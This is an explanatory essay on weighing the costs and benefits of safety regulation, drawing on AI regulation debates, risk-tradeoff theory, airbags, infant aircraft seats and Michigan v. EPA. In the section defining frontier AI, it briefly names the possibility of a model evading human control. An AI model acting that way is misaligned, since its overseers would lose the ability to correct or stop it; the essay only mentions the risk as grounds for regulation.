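# Judging whether AI safety regulation does more harm than good

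## What it means for a regulation to do more harm than good

A safety regulation does more harm than good when the damage and expense it causes outweigh the harm it prevents. Critics have said this about rules on medicines, cars, pesticides and welfare payments, and more recently about proposals to regulate artificial intelligence. Some mean that AI rules would cost too much, while others mean that the rules would make AI more dangerous or give a few companies control of it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

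Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made one of the fuller arguments that AI safety regulation could do more harm than good. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he warned lawmakers against "a cure which is worse than the disease". He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper published the same month by 24 researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed that governments develop safety standards for the most capable models, require developers to report on their work, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Howard wanted lawmakers to regulate what people do with AI and leave the development of models alone. He also wanted them to support open-source models, which anyone can download and run, because he feared that controls on development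 would reserve the strongest systems for a few firms.

The two sides agreed that regulation could do harm. Anderljung and colleagues concede that it could burden research on AI safety, and so worsen the problem it targets, and that it can strengthen the companies already in the market. They saw these dangers as reasons to design the rules carefully, whereas Howard saw the danger of concentrated power as a reason not to write rules of this type.

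### Frontier AI and the rules proposed for it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anderljung and colleagues add a condition: the model could have capabilities that threaten public safety severely, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or evading human control. The word "could" matters here, because it brings a model under the rules before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. The main kinds of rule are these:

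- Disclosure: developers tell a regulator or the public what they are building, how they tested it and what has gone wrong.
- Testing and audit: developers check their models for dangerous capabilities, and outsiders check the developers.
- Licensing: developers need a government's permission before they release a model widely, and perhaps before they train it.
- Limits on release: a model stays unreleased, or goes only to certain users, countries or uses.
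- A pause: developers stop training more capable models for a fixed time or until they meet some condition.

Few critics object to all five. Howard objects to licensing and other controls on the models themselves, but he favours disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks and audits in some cases. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) makes a different complaint, about a limit on release. It argues that consumers lose out from a Trump administration order that barred the export of two models by the developer Anthropic, Claude Mythos and Fable 5. So nobody can test the claim that "AI regulation does more harm than good" until the critic names the rule.

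### The medical comparison

The saying that a cure can be worse than the disease is at least two thousand years old, according to Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*. Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, looked at research on "iatrogenic" injuries, which are those caused by medical treatment. In the most thorough study Wiener could find, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, researchers examined more than 30,000 records from over 50 hospitals in New York State. They found that 3.7% of hospitalisations led to an iatrogenic injury, and that about 14% of those injuries were fatal.

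Two details of that study apply to regulation. First, 72.3% of the injuries happened without a physician's error. Competent people following good practice caused them, often because one part of the hospital did not know what another part was doing. A rule can likewise cause harm even if no one was foolish or corrupt. Second, the researchers took care to distinguish harm caused by treatment from harm caused by illness. Very sick patients receive riskier treatment and also fare worse whatever the treatment, so a patient who declines after surgery was not necessarily harmed by it. Similarly, governments tend to regulate industries that are already dangerous, so accidents in a regulated industry are poor evidence that the regulation caused them.

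The 3.7% also counts only harm and leaves out everyone the hospitals cured. Wiener says explicitly that his examples do not amount to a case against regulation. He thinks it "almost sure" that three decades of risk regulation had, overall, helped more than they had hurt, though he admits that the data are thin and that nobody can observe what would have happened if governments had chosen differently. The evidence is even weaker for frontier AI, because there is no body of cases comparable to the Harvard researchers' 30,000 patient records from which to learn what AI rules do.

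### Target risk, countervailing risk and the baseline

Wiener's simplest example is a country whose citizens all shower every morning. The *target risk* is the harm that a measure is meant to reduce, which here is discomfort, sleepiness and body odour. A *countervailing risk* is a harm that the measure itself creates or increases, such as soap in the eye or a fall in the tub. On the figures Wiener cites, bathtub accidents killed roughly 300 Americans a year and injured about 150,000. The shower also has ordinary costs in time and hot water. It may have an *ancillary benefit*, a good effect outside the target risk, if the heat loosens a stiff back.

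The *baseline* is what would happen without the measure. A citizen who skipped the shower would do something else with those minutes, and Wiener suggests, deadpan, that he might read articles on risk analysis and suffer paper cuts and anxiety. Those injuries have to come off the shower's account, because only the difference between the two mornings counts. With the baseline fixed, the *net benefit* follows:

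net benefit = target risk reduced + ancillary benefits − countervailing risks − costs

A rule does more harm than good when this sum is negative. Wiener uses a shorter expression, ΔTR − ΔCR, the fall in the target risk minus the rise in countervailing risks, and keeps the costs separate. He uses it to argue against two popular maxims. A regulator who followed "Do no harm" would reject any measure with a countervailing risk, however much good it did. That would have ruled out driver-side airbags, which American regulators reported in 1997 had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Under "Ignore side effects", a regulator would approve a measure even if its side effects exceeded its gains.

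A rule can do more good than harm and still be the wrong rule. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children by the same date. That is a net gain of 132 lives compared with having no airbag, but a better airbag might have saved the adults without killing the children.

Much of the disagreement over AI rules is about the baseline, or what would happen without them. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that suffered a cyberattack involving OpenAI's models in 2026. The conservative site Townhall, in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026), quotes him as saying that existing law on cyberattacks already works well and mainly needs enforcement and some adaptation. If he is right, existing law already provides part of the protection that a new rule promises, and the rule should be credited only with the protection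 it adds. But his remark is a judgement about how well current law deters attacks by AI systems, and that law had not prevented the recent attack on his own company.

The baseline against which a regulation is judged can also change. England made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1853 and voluntary again in 1948. In Wiener's account, the disease had by then almost vanished and the vaccine was making more people ill than the virus was. This happened because the danger from smallpox had shrunk, not because the vaccine's side effects had become worse.

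### Four claims that people run together

In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) sorted the standard objections to reform into three theses: futility (the reform will change nothing), perversity (it will worsen the problem it addresses) and jeopardy (it will endanger something valuable that society has already won). The ordinary complaint about expense is a fourth objection. Each of the four concerns a different part of the sum above.

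**The losses outweigh the gain.** The rule reduces the target risk as intended, but the expense, delay and lost benefits outweigh that reduction. The critic needs to estimate both the losses and the risk reduced, in terms that allow a comparison. Hirschman thought this kind of argument persuades fewer people than the others because the comparison is difficult and partly subjective. When AI executives asked for regulation in September 2026, Donald Trump took both estimates for granted. He replied that strong rules would bankrupt the industry's leaders and that the danger is a hoax, as quoted in The New Republic's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, has accused Anthropic of seeking *regulatory capture*, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Both men oppose the regulation,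 but their objections conflict, because a rule that bankrupts the leading companies does little to serve them.

**The rule achieves nothing.** To establish that a rule leaves its target risk unchanged, a critic has to show that people evade it or would have behaved the same way without it. Howard calls the attempt to control AI "pointless and ineffective", arguing that anyone can copy a model's files and that volunteers could train large models together on home computers. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* sets out the equivalent objection to a pause, that the United States and China would not keep to it because each fears falling behind.

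The strength of the futility claim depends a good deal on how many developers a regulator must watch. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a short summary of the white paper, put the cost of a frontier model at upwards of hundreds of millions of dollars, so the rules would reach only a handful of companies. The economist Robin Hanson expects that number to grow. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year. A rule tied to a fixed level of capability would then cover more and more developers. A rule that applied only to the best current models would avoid this for a while, but Hanson argues that if it held those models back, other models would catch up and come under it too.

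**The rule increases the harm it targets.** This is perversity, or *backfire*. It is the boldest of the four because the target risk has to end up higher than the baseline, and a plausible mechanism is not enough to show that it does. Hirschman's example is the seat belt. Some drivers may be less careful when they wear one, and some accidents may follow, but he thought it quite unlikely that total deaths would rise. Similarly, the concession by Anderljung and colleagues about safety research identifies a way a rule could backfire. To show that a rule does backfire, a critic would need to know how much safety work it displaces and how much danger it removes, and show that the first effect is larger.

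**The rule damages something else of value.** A rule may reduce the risk it targets but harm competition, privacy, political freedom or the pace of medical research. Hirschman used "jeopardy" narrowly, to mean a threat to an earlier reform, and Howard's claim that AI controls could roll back the gains of the Enlightenment fits that definition. Hanson fears that an agency set up to regulate AI would expand until it covered most software and hardware. Evidence for such claims has to show that the rule caused the loss and measure the loss from the baseline. Wiener gives the example of critics of toxic-waste clean-ups, who cite the accidents that clean-up workers suffer instead of how much more dangerous the work is than the jobs those workers would otherwise have had. Even when the loss is well measured, people still have to judge how much the damaged thing is worth against the harm prevented.

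The claims also have different implications if true. A futile rule does more harm than good if it has any real downside. A rule that backfires also does more harm than good, unless its side benefits are large. A rule that damages something else may still be well worth having.

### Objections by habit

Hirschman wanted to show how mechanically people use these arguments. He traced the perversity thesis from the French Revolution through the extension of the vote to the welfare state, and found critics in each period claiming that reform would produce the opposite of its aim. He concluded, with equal emphasis, that opponents of reform constantly appeal to perverse effects and that such effects are much rarer than the appeals suggest.

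His best evidence for the second is a case he checked himself. In 1936 Colombia passed a land law to turn tenants into owners. According to most local accounts, it did the reverse, because landlords evicted their tenants before the law could help them. Hirschman went through the historical record and concluded that these accounts were unjust and the law had done a fair amount of good. This one case cannot show how often rules backfire, but it shows that a story of backfire can become widely believed without anyone having verified it. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), which examines more recent uses of the three theses, accepts that evidence sometimes supports them but describes them as often "evidence-free speculations".

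A habitual argument can still be true. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution would end in oligarchy and massacre, and Hirschman grants that he foresaw its course uncannily well. Hirschman also noticed that reformers have habitual arguments. In The American Prospect, after his 1991 book on the subject, he listed the claim that disaster will follow unless the reform passes at once, and he advised reformers to give it up. Advocates of AI regulation rely heavily on that claim. They can fairly reply that a warning of disaster is sometimes correct, but then they must provide evidence for theirs, just as Howard must for his.

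Howard's essay contains all three theses, which is unusual. Hirschman observed that different critics generally argue futility and perversity, because it is hard to argue that a reform will do nothing and also that it will do great damage. Howard can avoid the contradiction if the controls restrict only the law-abiding, so that ordinary researchers lose access to the strongest models while rich companies and thieves keep it. But the two arguments still conflict, because the easier it is for volunteers to train a powerful model at home, the less a licensing law can reserve such models for a few firms.

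Hirschman expected backfire to be rare because governments usually make policy in small, repeated steps, so they notice when a measure is going wrong and correct it. That may not hold for AI. Howard's reply, in effect, is that controls on AI development might be impossible to undo. Anderljung and colleagues raise a similar concern, warning that premature rules could ossify and calling for regular updates. A disclosure rule that turns out badly is fairly easy to repeal, but a licensing system may not be once companies and officials depend on it.

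## How protective rules create new risks

Hirschman thought that a rule rarely increases the harm it targets, but many rules create some new danger alongside the protection they give. Graham and Wiener (1995) gathered American case studies of these countervailing risks in *Risk vs. Risk*, on subjects from drinking water to elderly drivers. They sorted the risks by whether the new risk is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. Esty's review, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, lists the four resulting types.

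| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of risk** | *Risk offset*: manufacturers replace a chemical that damages the ozone layer with another that also damages it. | *Risk transfer*: airbags save adults in car crashes but kill some children. |
| **Different kind of risk** | *Risk substitution*: a town puts less chlorine in its water, so residents face less cancer but more waterborne disease. | *Risk transformation*: a ban on asbestos prevents cancers in people exposed to it, but cars with poorer brake linings kill motorists. |

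The ozone example comes from Sunstein's *Health-Health Tradeoffs* (1996) and the asbestos example from Wiener, who uses his examples to show how widespread such trade-offs are. He also warns that some claims about them are no doubt exaggerated.

Countervailing risks of the same type can differ greatly in size. According to the book's chapter on drinking water, the extra disease from cutting chlorine would probably far outweigh the cancers avoided. The chapter on fish also describes a risk substitution, since people who eat more fish to protect their hearts take in contaminants that can cause cancer, but this cancer risk is minute compared with the benefit.

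One rule can also create several types of risk. American fuel economy standards make cars cheaper to run, so people drive more. They raise the price of new cars, so people keep their older, less efficient ones for longer. Both responses offset some of the fuel saved. Manufacturers also met the standards partly by building smaller cars, which protect their occupants less well in a crash.

### Airbags and the risk protection frontier

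In 1984 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets American car safety standards, told manufacturers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. Only 12.5% of people wore a seat belt at the time. According to *The Unintended Consequences of Safety Regulation* (Abdukadirov, 2013), a study from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, the agency had no reliable data on how airbags performed on real roads. The agency relied on engineering judgement and on crash tests with a dummy the size of an adult man. Congress made airbags compulsory in 1991.

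According to Wiener's 1997 figures, airbags had saved about 1,664 people and killed 51. Driver-side airbags had saved roughly 79 people for each driver they killed, and passenger-side airbags about five people for each child they killed. The airbag rule therefore saved lives overall but backfired for young children in the front seat. Abdukadirov cites an estimate that airbags cut deaths among adults by 24% but raised deaths among children under ten by 34%.

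Graham and Wiener use a graph to show the choice that regulators then faced. The vertical axis measures protection against the target risk, and the horizontal axis measures protection against the countervailing risk. The *risk protection frontier* is a curve that joins the best combinations society can achieve with the technology and money it has. A powerful airbag sits high on the curve, where adults are well protected and children are not. If engineers reduce the airbag's force, they move down the curve, and fewer children die but more adults do. Regulators cannot choose between those two points by calculating engineering efficiency, because the answer depends on how much weight people give to each group.

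A "smart" airbag, which adjusts to the person in the seat, saves more adults and more children than a standard one. It is a *risk-superior option*, a measure that lowers both the target risk and the countervailing risk. But until someone invents such an option and pays for it, regulators have to trade protection for adults against protection for children. The agency made such a trade in 1997, when it allowed manufacturers to fit less forceful airbags.

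### Separate seats for infants on aircraft

American airlines let a child under two fly free on an adult's lap. An infant in a child seat would be safer in a crash, but the Federal Aviation Administration has declined to require one. It argues that some families would drive instead of buying another ticket, and that more people would die on the roads than the seats would save. In *Allow Carriers on Planes* (2026), the blogger Jeff Kaufman calls this one of his favourite examples of thoughtful rulemaking.

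The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) gives the calculation:

1. Child seats would have saved three infants in American airline accidents over 32 years, and none since 1994. The FAA therefore expects a rule to save at most one infant every 10 to 15 years.
2. The average party travelling with an infant has 3.2 members, including the infant. An extra ticket would raise its costs by 45%.
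3. The FAA assumes that a third of families would switch to driving for trips under 500 miles, with the share falling to 5% for trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. Overall, about 14% of the families would switch.
4. These families would drive 6.4 billion extra miles over ten years. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, 72 more people would die. Over 15 years the figure is 115.

If the FAA is right, the rule would cause about 72 deaths while preventing one. The FAA says its conclusion would hold even if it had overstated the road deaths fivefold, which would still leave about 14. The third step is the weak one, because the FAA chose the one-third figure by judgement and admits that nobody has firmly established how readily travellers switch between planes and cars.

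*Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) calculates how many families would have to drive instead of fly for a rule requiring child seats on planes to do more harm than good, rather than guessing how many would. Newman and colleagues estimate that the seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year, with a range from 0.05 to 1.6 depending on how well they work. Extra road deaths would cancel that gain if about 5% of families drove instead. The threshold is higher if the diverted trips are short or the drivers are unusually safe, but Newman and colleagues thought it unlikely to exceed 15%.

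Newman and colleagues estimate that the rule would save four lives a decade, while the FAA estimates one. The FAA's later calculation also misuses a figure from their paper. To allow for sober, careful family drivers, the FAA multiplies its road death rate by 0.53 and credits that number to Newman and colleagues. In their paper, 0.53 is the adjustment for rural interstate roads, which the FAA had already made. Their adjustments for the driver's age and sobriety multiply to 0.42, which would bring the 72 deaths down to about 57. The FAA's conclusion still holds, because 57 deaths is far more than the one life it expects the rule to save.

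The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, supports the rule and rejects the argument that it would lead families to drive instead of fly. In *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004), NTSB staff object that nobody has data on how families would respond, and that fatal airline accidents are too rare to support predictions. They looked instead at periods when many people had stopped flying. Between 2000 and 2002, a period that includes the September 2001 attacks, the number of domestic airline passengers fell by 8.3%. Deaths in cars and light trucks rose by just over 1%, but deaths of vehicle occupants under five fell by 12.4%, from 539 to 472.

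The NTSB is right that nobody has observed the effect the FAA predicts, but these figures cannot settle the dispute because they could not have revealed that effect. The FAA predicts about seven extra deaths a year, too few to notice in a national total of tens of thousands. Its prediction also covers parents, older children and other road users, whereas the NTSB's most favourable figure covers only children under five. Deaths in that age group were falling anyway, and the staff credit child car seats with much of the decline.

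Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon studied the same period and reached the opposite conclusion. They looked at the airport screening that the government introduced after the attacks. According to Abdukadirov, they found that the inconvenience led 6% of passengers to drive instead of fly, and that more than 100 road deaths in the last quarter of 2002 could be linked to it. Driving carried almost nine times the risk of death per mile than flying did. It is hard to separate people who drove to avoid the queues from people who were afraid to fly, and only the first group's deaths count against the screening rule. The estimate also leaves out any attacks that the screening prevented, so it measures a countervailing risk and not the net benefit.

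The NTSB also has an argument that does not depend on the total number of deaths. Passengers must stow a bag for take-off but may hold a child of the same weight, and NTSB staff see no more reason to exempt infants from restraints than to exempt people over 80. Someone who accepts this argument still has to decide whether equal protection on the aircraft is worth extra deaths on the road.

Families could avoid that choice if airlines let parents reserve an empty adjacent seat for free, a suggestion Miller passes on in *Tips from Other Journals*. This would be a risk-superior option, because the infant would be safer and the family would have no new reason to drive. But it works only when the plane has empty seats. The FAA reported in 2011 that airlines were filling 83% of their seats, and it concluded that most families would end up paying for a seat.

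### Drivers who take less care

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safety devices by driving less carefully. A driver who expects to survive a crash has less reason to slow down, so faster driving offsets some of the protection. Economists call this the Peltzman effect.

How much people change their behavior in response to a safety measure matters more than whether they change it at all. Suppose a device halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash. Drivers would have to crash twice as often before it stopped saving drivers' lives. Pedestrians and cyclists gain nothing from the device, so any increase in careless driving makes them worse off. A device can therefore save lives overall while shifting risk to people outside the car.

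Abdukadirov's main evidence for the effect comes from compulsory car insurance. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states that required insurance with states that did not, controlling for the number of cars and for social and economic conditions. They estimated that traffic deaths rose by 2% for each percentage-point drop in the share of uninsured drivers. Taken literally, a law that cut that share by five points would raise deaths by 10%, which is a very large effect for a change in who pays for accidents.

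The study supports Peltzman's general idea that people take less care when an accident would do them less harm. It is weaker evidence about seat belts and airbags, because insurance reduces a driver's financial loss from a crash but not their injuries. It also doesn't show that safety devices have increased total deaths, the claim Hirschman doubted.

People can also respond to a warning with too much caution. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration advised pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children to eat less of certain high-mercury fish. Officials expected people to switch to safer fish. Instead, many cut back on all fish and lost nutrients that infants need for healthy development. Abdukadirov believes the loss outweighed the benefit of avoiding mercury.

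### Whether compliance costs kill

Another argument is that any sufficiently expensive rule causes deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to die younger. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called this "richer is safer". A rule that costs households money leaves them less to spend on things that protect them, such as better housing, smoke detectors, safer cars and medical care.

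Ralph Keeney estimated that a rule costing more than about $17 million to $21 million per life saved, in 2012 dollars, would cause more deaths through poverty than it prevented. Later estimates of this threshold ranged from $6.5 million to $20 million. Abdukadirov applies the idea to an American ban on asbestos products that would have cost as much as $70 million per life saved. At that cost and a threshold of $20 million, the ban would have caused more than three deaths for each one it prevented.

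Wiener insists that this is not a countervailing risk, and he uses a hospital to explain the difference. Money spent on one patient is unavailable for another because money is scarce, but a drug's side effects would occur even if the drug were free and plentiful. Similarly, an expensive rule may have no significant side effects, while one that costs nothing can create a new danger. Sealing a draughty house, for example, saves energy and money but may trap pollutants indoors. The infant-seat case looks like a mixture of the two because the price of a ticket triggers the harm, but the families die in car crashes, not from poverty.

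Poverty is linked to early death, but lower income may not cause all of the extra deaths, because illness also makes people poor. Sunstein reproduces a table of studies showing that a very large one, by the National Institutes of Health, did not control for people's earlier health or education. Some smaller studies controlled for earlier disability and education and still found that income had an effect.

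Even if lower income causes deaths, it is hard to say how many a particular rule causes. Wiener cites research by John Graham and two colleagues which found that permanent and temporary changes in income have very different effects on health. An analyst therefore cannot treat a one-off compliance cost as a permanent loss of income. Some of the money also becomes income for the people who do the compliance work, so only the net loss to households can matter. Judge Stephen Williams used Keeney's estimate in a workplace safety case to argue that an agency which ignores costs may be ignoring deaths. He later questioned how such calculations estimate the share of extra income that people spend on health.

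All this makes the thresholds too uncertain to decide a close case. They are reasonable grounds for doubting a rule that costs $70 million per life saved, but so is ordinary cost accounting. An analyst who has already counted the $70 million as a cost would count it twice by also adding the deaths it supposedly causes.

### Why regulators miss side effects

Wiener blames the way governments organise regulation more than the people who do it. Like hospital departments, agencies often do not know what the others are doing. Each is responsible for its own area, and the side effects of its decisions often fall in another agency's area. Sunstein's example is nuclear power. One American agency can make nuclear plants safer but more expensive, which leads utilities to burn more coal. A different agency deals with the pollution from the coal, and neither is responsible for the total risk from electricity.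 According to Esty's summary, Graham and Wiener place the real fault with Congress, which writes narrow laws and oversees the agencies through separate committees.

Regulators, like everyone, also pay selective attention to risks. Kip Viscusi and James Hamilton found that the Environmental Protection Agency set stricter clean-up targets for chemicals that the press often mentioned than for equally risky chemicals that got less coverage. Similarly, an infant's death in a plane crash is more visible than a family's death on a motorway. In an editorial on the infant-seat study, Bishai (2003) recommended Albert Schweitzer's advice to "think occasionally of the suffering of which you spare yourself the sight".

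Interest groups make some of that suffering easier to ignore. In 2005 Congress required fuel producers to add ethanol to petrol, with support from environmentalists and farmers who grew the corn for it. The price of corn rose, and the people who could least afford the increase lived abroad and had nobody to speak for them when Congress passed the rule. Abdukadirov cites an estimate that biofuels and their consequences caused 70–75% of a rise in world food prices. That figure includes the effects of speculation and other countries' export bans, so it overstates the effect of the American rule alone.

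Looking for side effects takes time and money, and people go on suffering from the target risk in the meantime. Wiener therefore wants agencies to keep the combined burden of analysis and mistakes as low as possible, rather than investigate every possible side effect. This means studying a decision more closely when the stakes are high and less closely when it is urgent. He also proposes that governments appoint "primary risk managers", who would oversee the specialist agencies as a family doctor keeps track of a patient's treatments. Esty would go further and give a small central group of experts authority over several agencies.

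American agencies have had official guidance since 2003 to consider countervailing risks. Abdukadirov says few do so thoroughly, though his evidence is thin. He searched the government's register of regulations for terms such as "countervailing risk" and found few results. That search would miss an agency that described the same problem in other words, as the FAA does in its paper on infant seats.

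Nobody knows how often new risks cancel a rule's benefits. *Redistributing Risk* gives some support to Wiener's favourable verdict on risk regulation as a whole. Whipple thinks in that paper that many, perhaps most, safety measures work without conspicuously shifting risk elsewhere. Abdukadirov expects trade-offs to become more common, because governments have already dealt with many of the largest dangers and have less to gain from each further rule. Air travel fits that pattern. American airlines had 25 deaths per 100 million people carried from 1987 to 1994, and 0.3 in the four years before the FAA's 2011 paper. As flying became safer, a child-seat rule could save fewer infants, while families who switched to driving still faced the dangers of the road.

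## Counting the harms and benefits on both sides

The argument about infant seats came down to one subtraction, deaths on the road against deaths in the air. Most rules also cost money, hold something useful back for a while and do some good that nobody was aiming at. The net benefit formula, with delay now written out among the costs, has a term for each:

net benefit = reduction in target risk + ancillary benefits − countervailing risks − compliance and delay costs

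To add these terms up, an analyst has to measure each one against the baseline and express them all in the same unit, usually dollars a year.

### The terms and the usual mistakes

The reduction in target risk is the part of the danger that the rule removes, which may be far smaller than the whole danger. Suppose an accident that would cost $100 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a rule lowers that chance to 0.9%. The expected loss falls from $1 billion a year to $900 million, so the rule is worth $100 million a year before subtracting its costs. An advocate who only describes the $100 billion accident has not shown how much the rule reduces the risk.

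Another mistake is to credit a rule with safety work that firms would have done anyway. Suppose a law makes ten AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, at $5 million each, and seven of them already run the same tests. The law adds three sets of tests, so its benefit is whatever danger those three reduce, and its cost is $15 million plus whatever the other seven spend on proving that they comply. Counting all ten overstates both the benefit and the cost, and counting ten on one side but three on the other biases the comparison. If competition would have led some of the seven to drop their tests within a year or two, the law also deserves credit for keeping those tests. The right baseline is therefore a forecast of what firms would do without the law, starting from what they do today.

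Ancillary benefits should be counted with the same care. A rule that makes developers guard their models against theft might also protect their customers' data, but that benefit doesn't count if a privacy law already forces the same firms to protect the data.

Compliance costs cover equipment, staff, testing and paperwork. McCabe (2026) writes in *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* that industry gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) predictions of these costs, which outside experts can then dispute. McCabe, who worked at the agency under Obama, says the predictions are not always accurate. A fine doesn't count as a compliance cost, because the government's gain cancels out the firm's loss.

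The cost of a delay is the benefits people miss while they wait. If a model would bring its users $1 billion of benefits a year and a rule holds it back for three months, the delay costs about $250 million. The delay doesn't cost the model's whole value, because users still get the model in the end.

A side effect can make a rule harmful on balance even if it is much smaller than the risk the rule removes. Wiener points out that the side effect only has to exceed the rule's benefit minus its cost. For example, a rule that prevents $100 million of harm, costs $90 million and causes $15 million of new harm leaves society $5 million worse off, even though it prevents almost seven times as much harm as it causes.

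### Michigan v. EPA

American law came close to adopting this test in the Supreme Court case *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA was to regulate toxic emissions from power plants, such as mercury, only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". Congress expected a separate programme against acid rain to cut these emissions too, so it told the EPA to study what danger remained before adding another rule. The EPA found that a serious danger did remain and decided to regulate, declaring cost irrelevant to that decision. Twenty-three states and several industry groups sued.

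The EPA had nevertheless estimated the costs and benefits, because a presidential order required it to. The result depends on whether the ancillary benefits count:

| | Without ancillary benefits | With ancillary benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits per year | $4–6 million | $37–90 billion |
| Costs per year | $9.6 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Net benefit per year | about −$9.6 billion | +$27.4 to +$80.4 billion |

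Both columns describe the same rule with the same effect on the air. The measures that cut toxic emissions would also cut particulate matter and sulphur dioxide, which the toxic-emissions programme doesn't cover. Almost all of the benefit that was given a monetary value came from reducing these other pollutants.

The $4–6 million covers only the benefits of cutting toxic emissions that the EPA could price. Justice Kagan's dissent in *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), which three colleagues joined, cites EPA findings that children whose mothers took in high doses of mercury during pregnancy have walked and talked late, and that some have had cerebral palsy. But the unpriced benefits would have to be worth more than $9.5 billion a year for the rule to pass in the first column.

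Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority of five. The government had conceded that it would call regulation appropriate even if the technology for removing the emissions harmed health more than the emissions did. Scalia replied that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does "significantly more harm than good". He added that compliance is only one kind of cost, since any disadvantage of a rule could be called a cost.

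The Supreme Court held that the EPA had to consider cost before deciding to regulate, but it left the method to the agency. It did not find that this rule did more harm than good. It also left open whether ancillary benefits may count, because the EPA had not based its decision on them.

Kagan agreed that an agency acts unreasonably if it gives cost no thought at all. Her argument was that the EPA had thought about cost at every later stage:

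1. It grouped plants by fuel and technology, so that a coal plant did not have to match an oil plant.
2. It set most limits at the level that the best-performing 12% of each group had already reached, and those plants had presumably chosen levels they could afford.
3. It let plants comply in cheaper ways, for example by averaging emissions across the units on one site.
4. It considered stricter limits and rejected nearly all of them as not worth the cost.
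5. It found in its final analysis that the benefits were up to nine times the costs, with as many as 11,000 fewer premature deaths a year.

She also argued that the EPA could not have measured the costs accurately before it set the limits. Scalia answered that the best plants might have cut their emissions because other laws forced them to, whatever the expense. He compared the EPA to a man who decides that buying a Ferrari is appropriate without thinking about money, because he plans to think about it when he chooses the sound system.

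Kagan has the stronger case that the rule did more good than harm, if ancillary benefits count. Scalia's procedural argument also has some force, because an agency that thinks cost is irrelevant has no reason to notice when a rule does more harm than good. But the timing problem Kagan describes is real and will recur with AI, because a legislature that passes a broad safety law and leaves the standards for later cannot know what those standards will cost.

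Ancillary benefits should count, because a person saved from heart disease by cleaner air gains just as much whichever programme cleaned the air. The best reason for caution is that a rule aimed directly at particulates might have delivered most of the gain for less than $9.6 billion. That is a reason to compare the two rules, not to value the benefit at zero. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Michigan v. EPA*, warns that courts might one day exclude ancillary benefits while still counting ancillary harms, because Scalia defined cost so broadly.

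### Helpful side effects

Two legal scholars had already accused analysts of that imbalance. In 2002 Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, complained that the study of countervailing risks, which Graham and Wiener call risk tradeoff analysis, finds only harmful side effects because it looks for no others. They collected examples of helpful ones:

- Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, meant to clean the air, also reduced accidental poisonings. By 1989 an idling new car gave off less than a sixtieth as much of the gas as a 1967 model. Accidental deaths from the gas halved, although the growth in population and traffic should have doubled them.
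- Towns and farms that treat waste water in artificial wetlands also reduce flooding and create habitat. More than 600 plant species live in such wetlands in the United States.
- A modest carbon tax of $25 a tonne would also cut other air pollutants. One model valued that at $13–14 for each tonne of carbon reduced, though eight earlier estimates of such benefits ranged from about $3 to $79.

Rascoff and Revesz also use Wiener's medical comparison to make the opposite point, that side effects can be beneficial. Doctors first used aspirin against pain and fever and now use it to prevent heart attacks. Thalidomide, which manufacturers withdrew in 1961 after it caused birth defects, returned in 1998 as a treatment for a complication of leprosy. People hear less about good side effects partly because American regulators require prompt reports of serious harm in drug trials but make no comparable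 effort to learn about unexpected benefits.

The thalidomide example is weaker than it looks, because a pregnant woman who took the drug for nausea gained nothing from its effect on leprosy. Treating leprosy was a separate use that doctors found for the drug. The exhaust limits are a much better example, because the same cleaner engines produced both effects.

Rascoff and Revesz blame the imbalance on the politics behind risk tradeoff analysis, which spread after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and again after Republicans won Congress in 1994, when politicians were looking for ways to restrain regulators. In 1992 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) held up limits on more than 600 workplace air contaminants, arguing that the expense would lower workers' incomes and so damage their health. OMB backed down under pressure from senators, and congressional auditors found that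 it had used the argument improperly. This history helps explain what analysts looked for, but it isn't evidence against any particular countervailing risk.

Graham and Wiener considered helpful side effects but expected them to be rarer than harmful ones. They argued that when an organised group presses a regulator to remove a danger, the regulator shifts it onto people who have no lobbyist to object. They saw no similar pressure to create unintended benefits for people outside the group. They thought a regulator who noticed such a benefit would ask the beneficiaries for political support or trim the rule to avoid giving the benefit away.

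Rascoff and Revesz reply that this covers only risks that move from one group to another, and Graham and Wiener's own table includes two types of risk that stay with the same people. They also think lobbying can favor side benefits. A group that wants a rule has good reason to propose a version with side benefits, because the beneficiaries become allies. Regulators often can't trim those benefits. For instance, strict limits on sulphur dioxide also reduce greenhouse gases, and no official has a motive to spend time preventing that.

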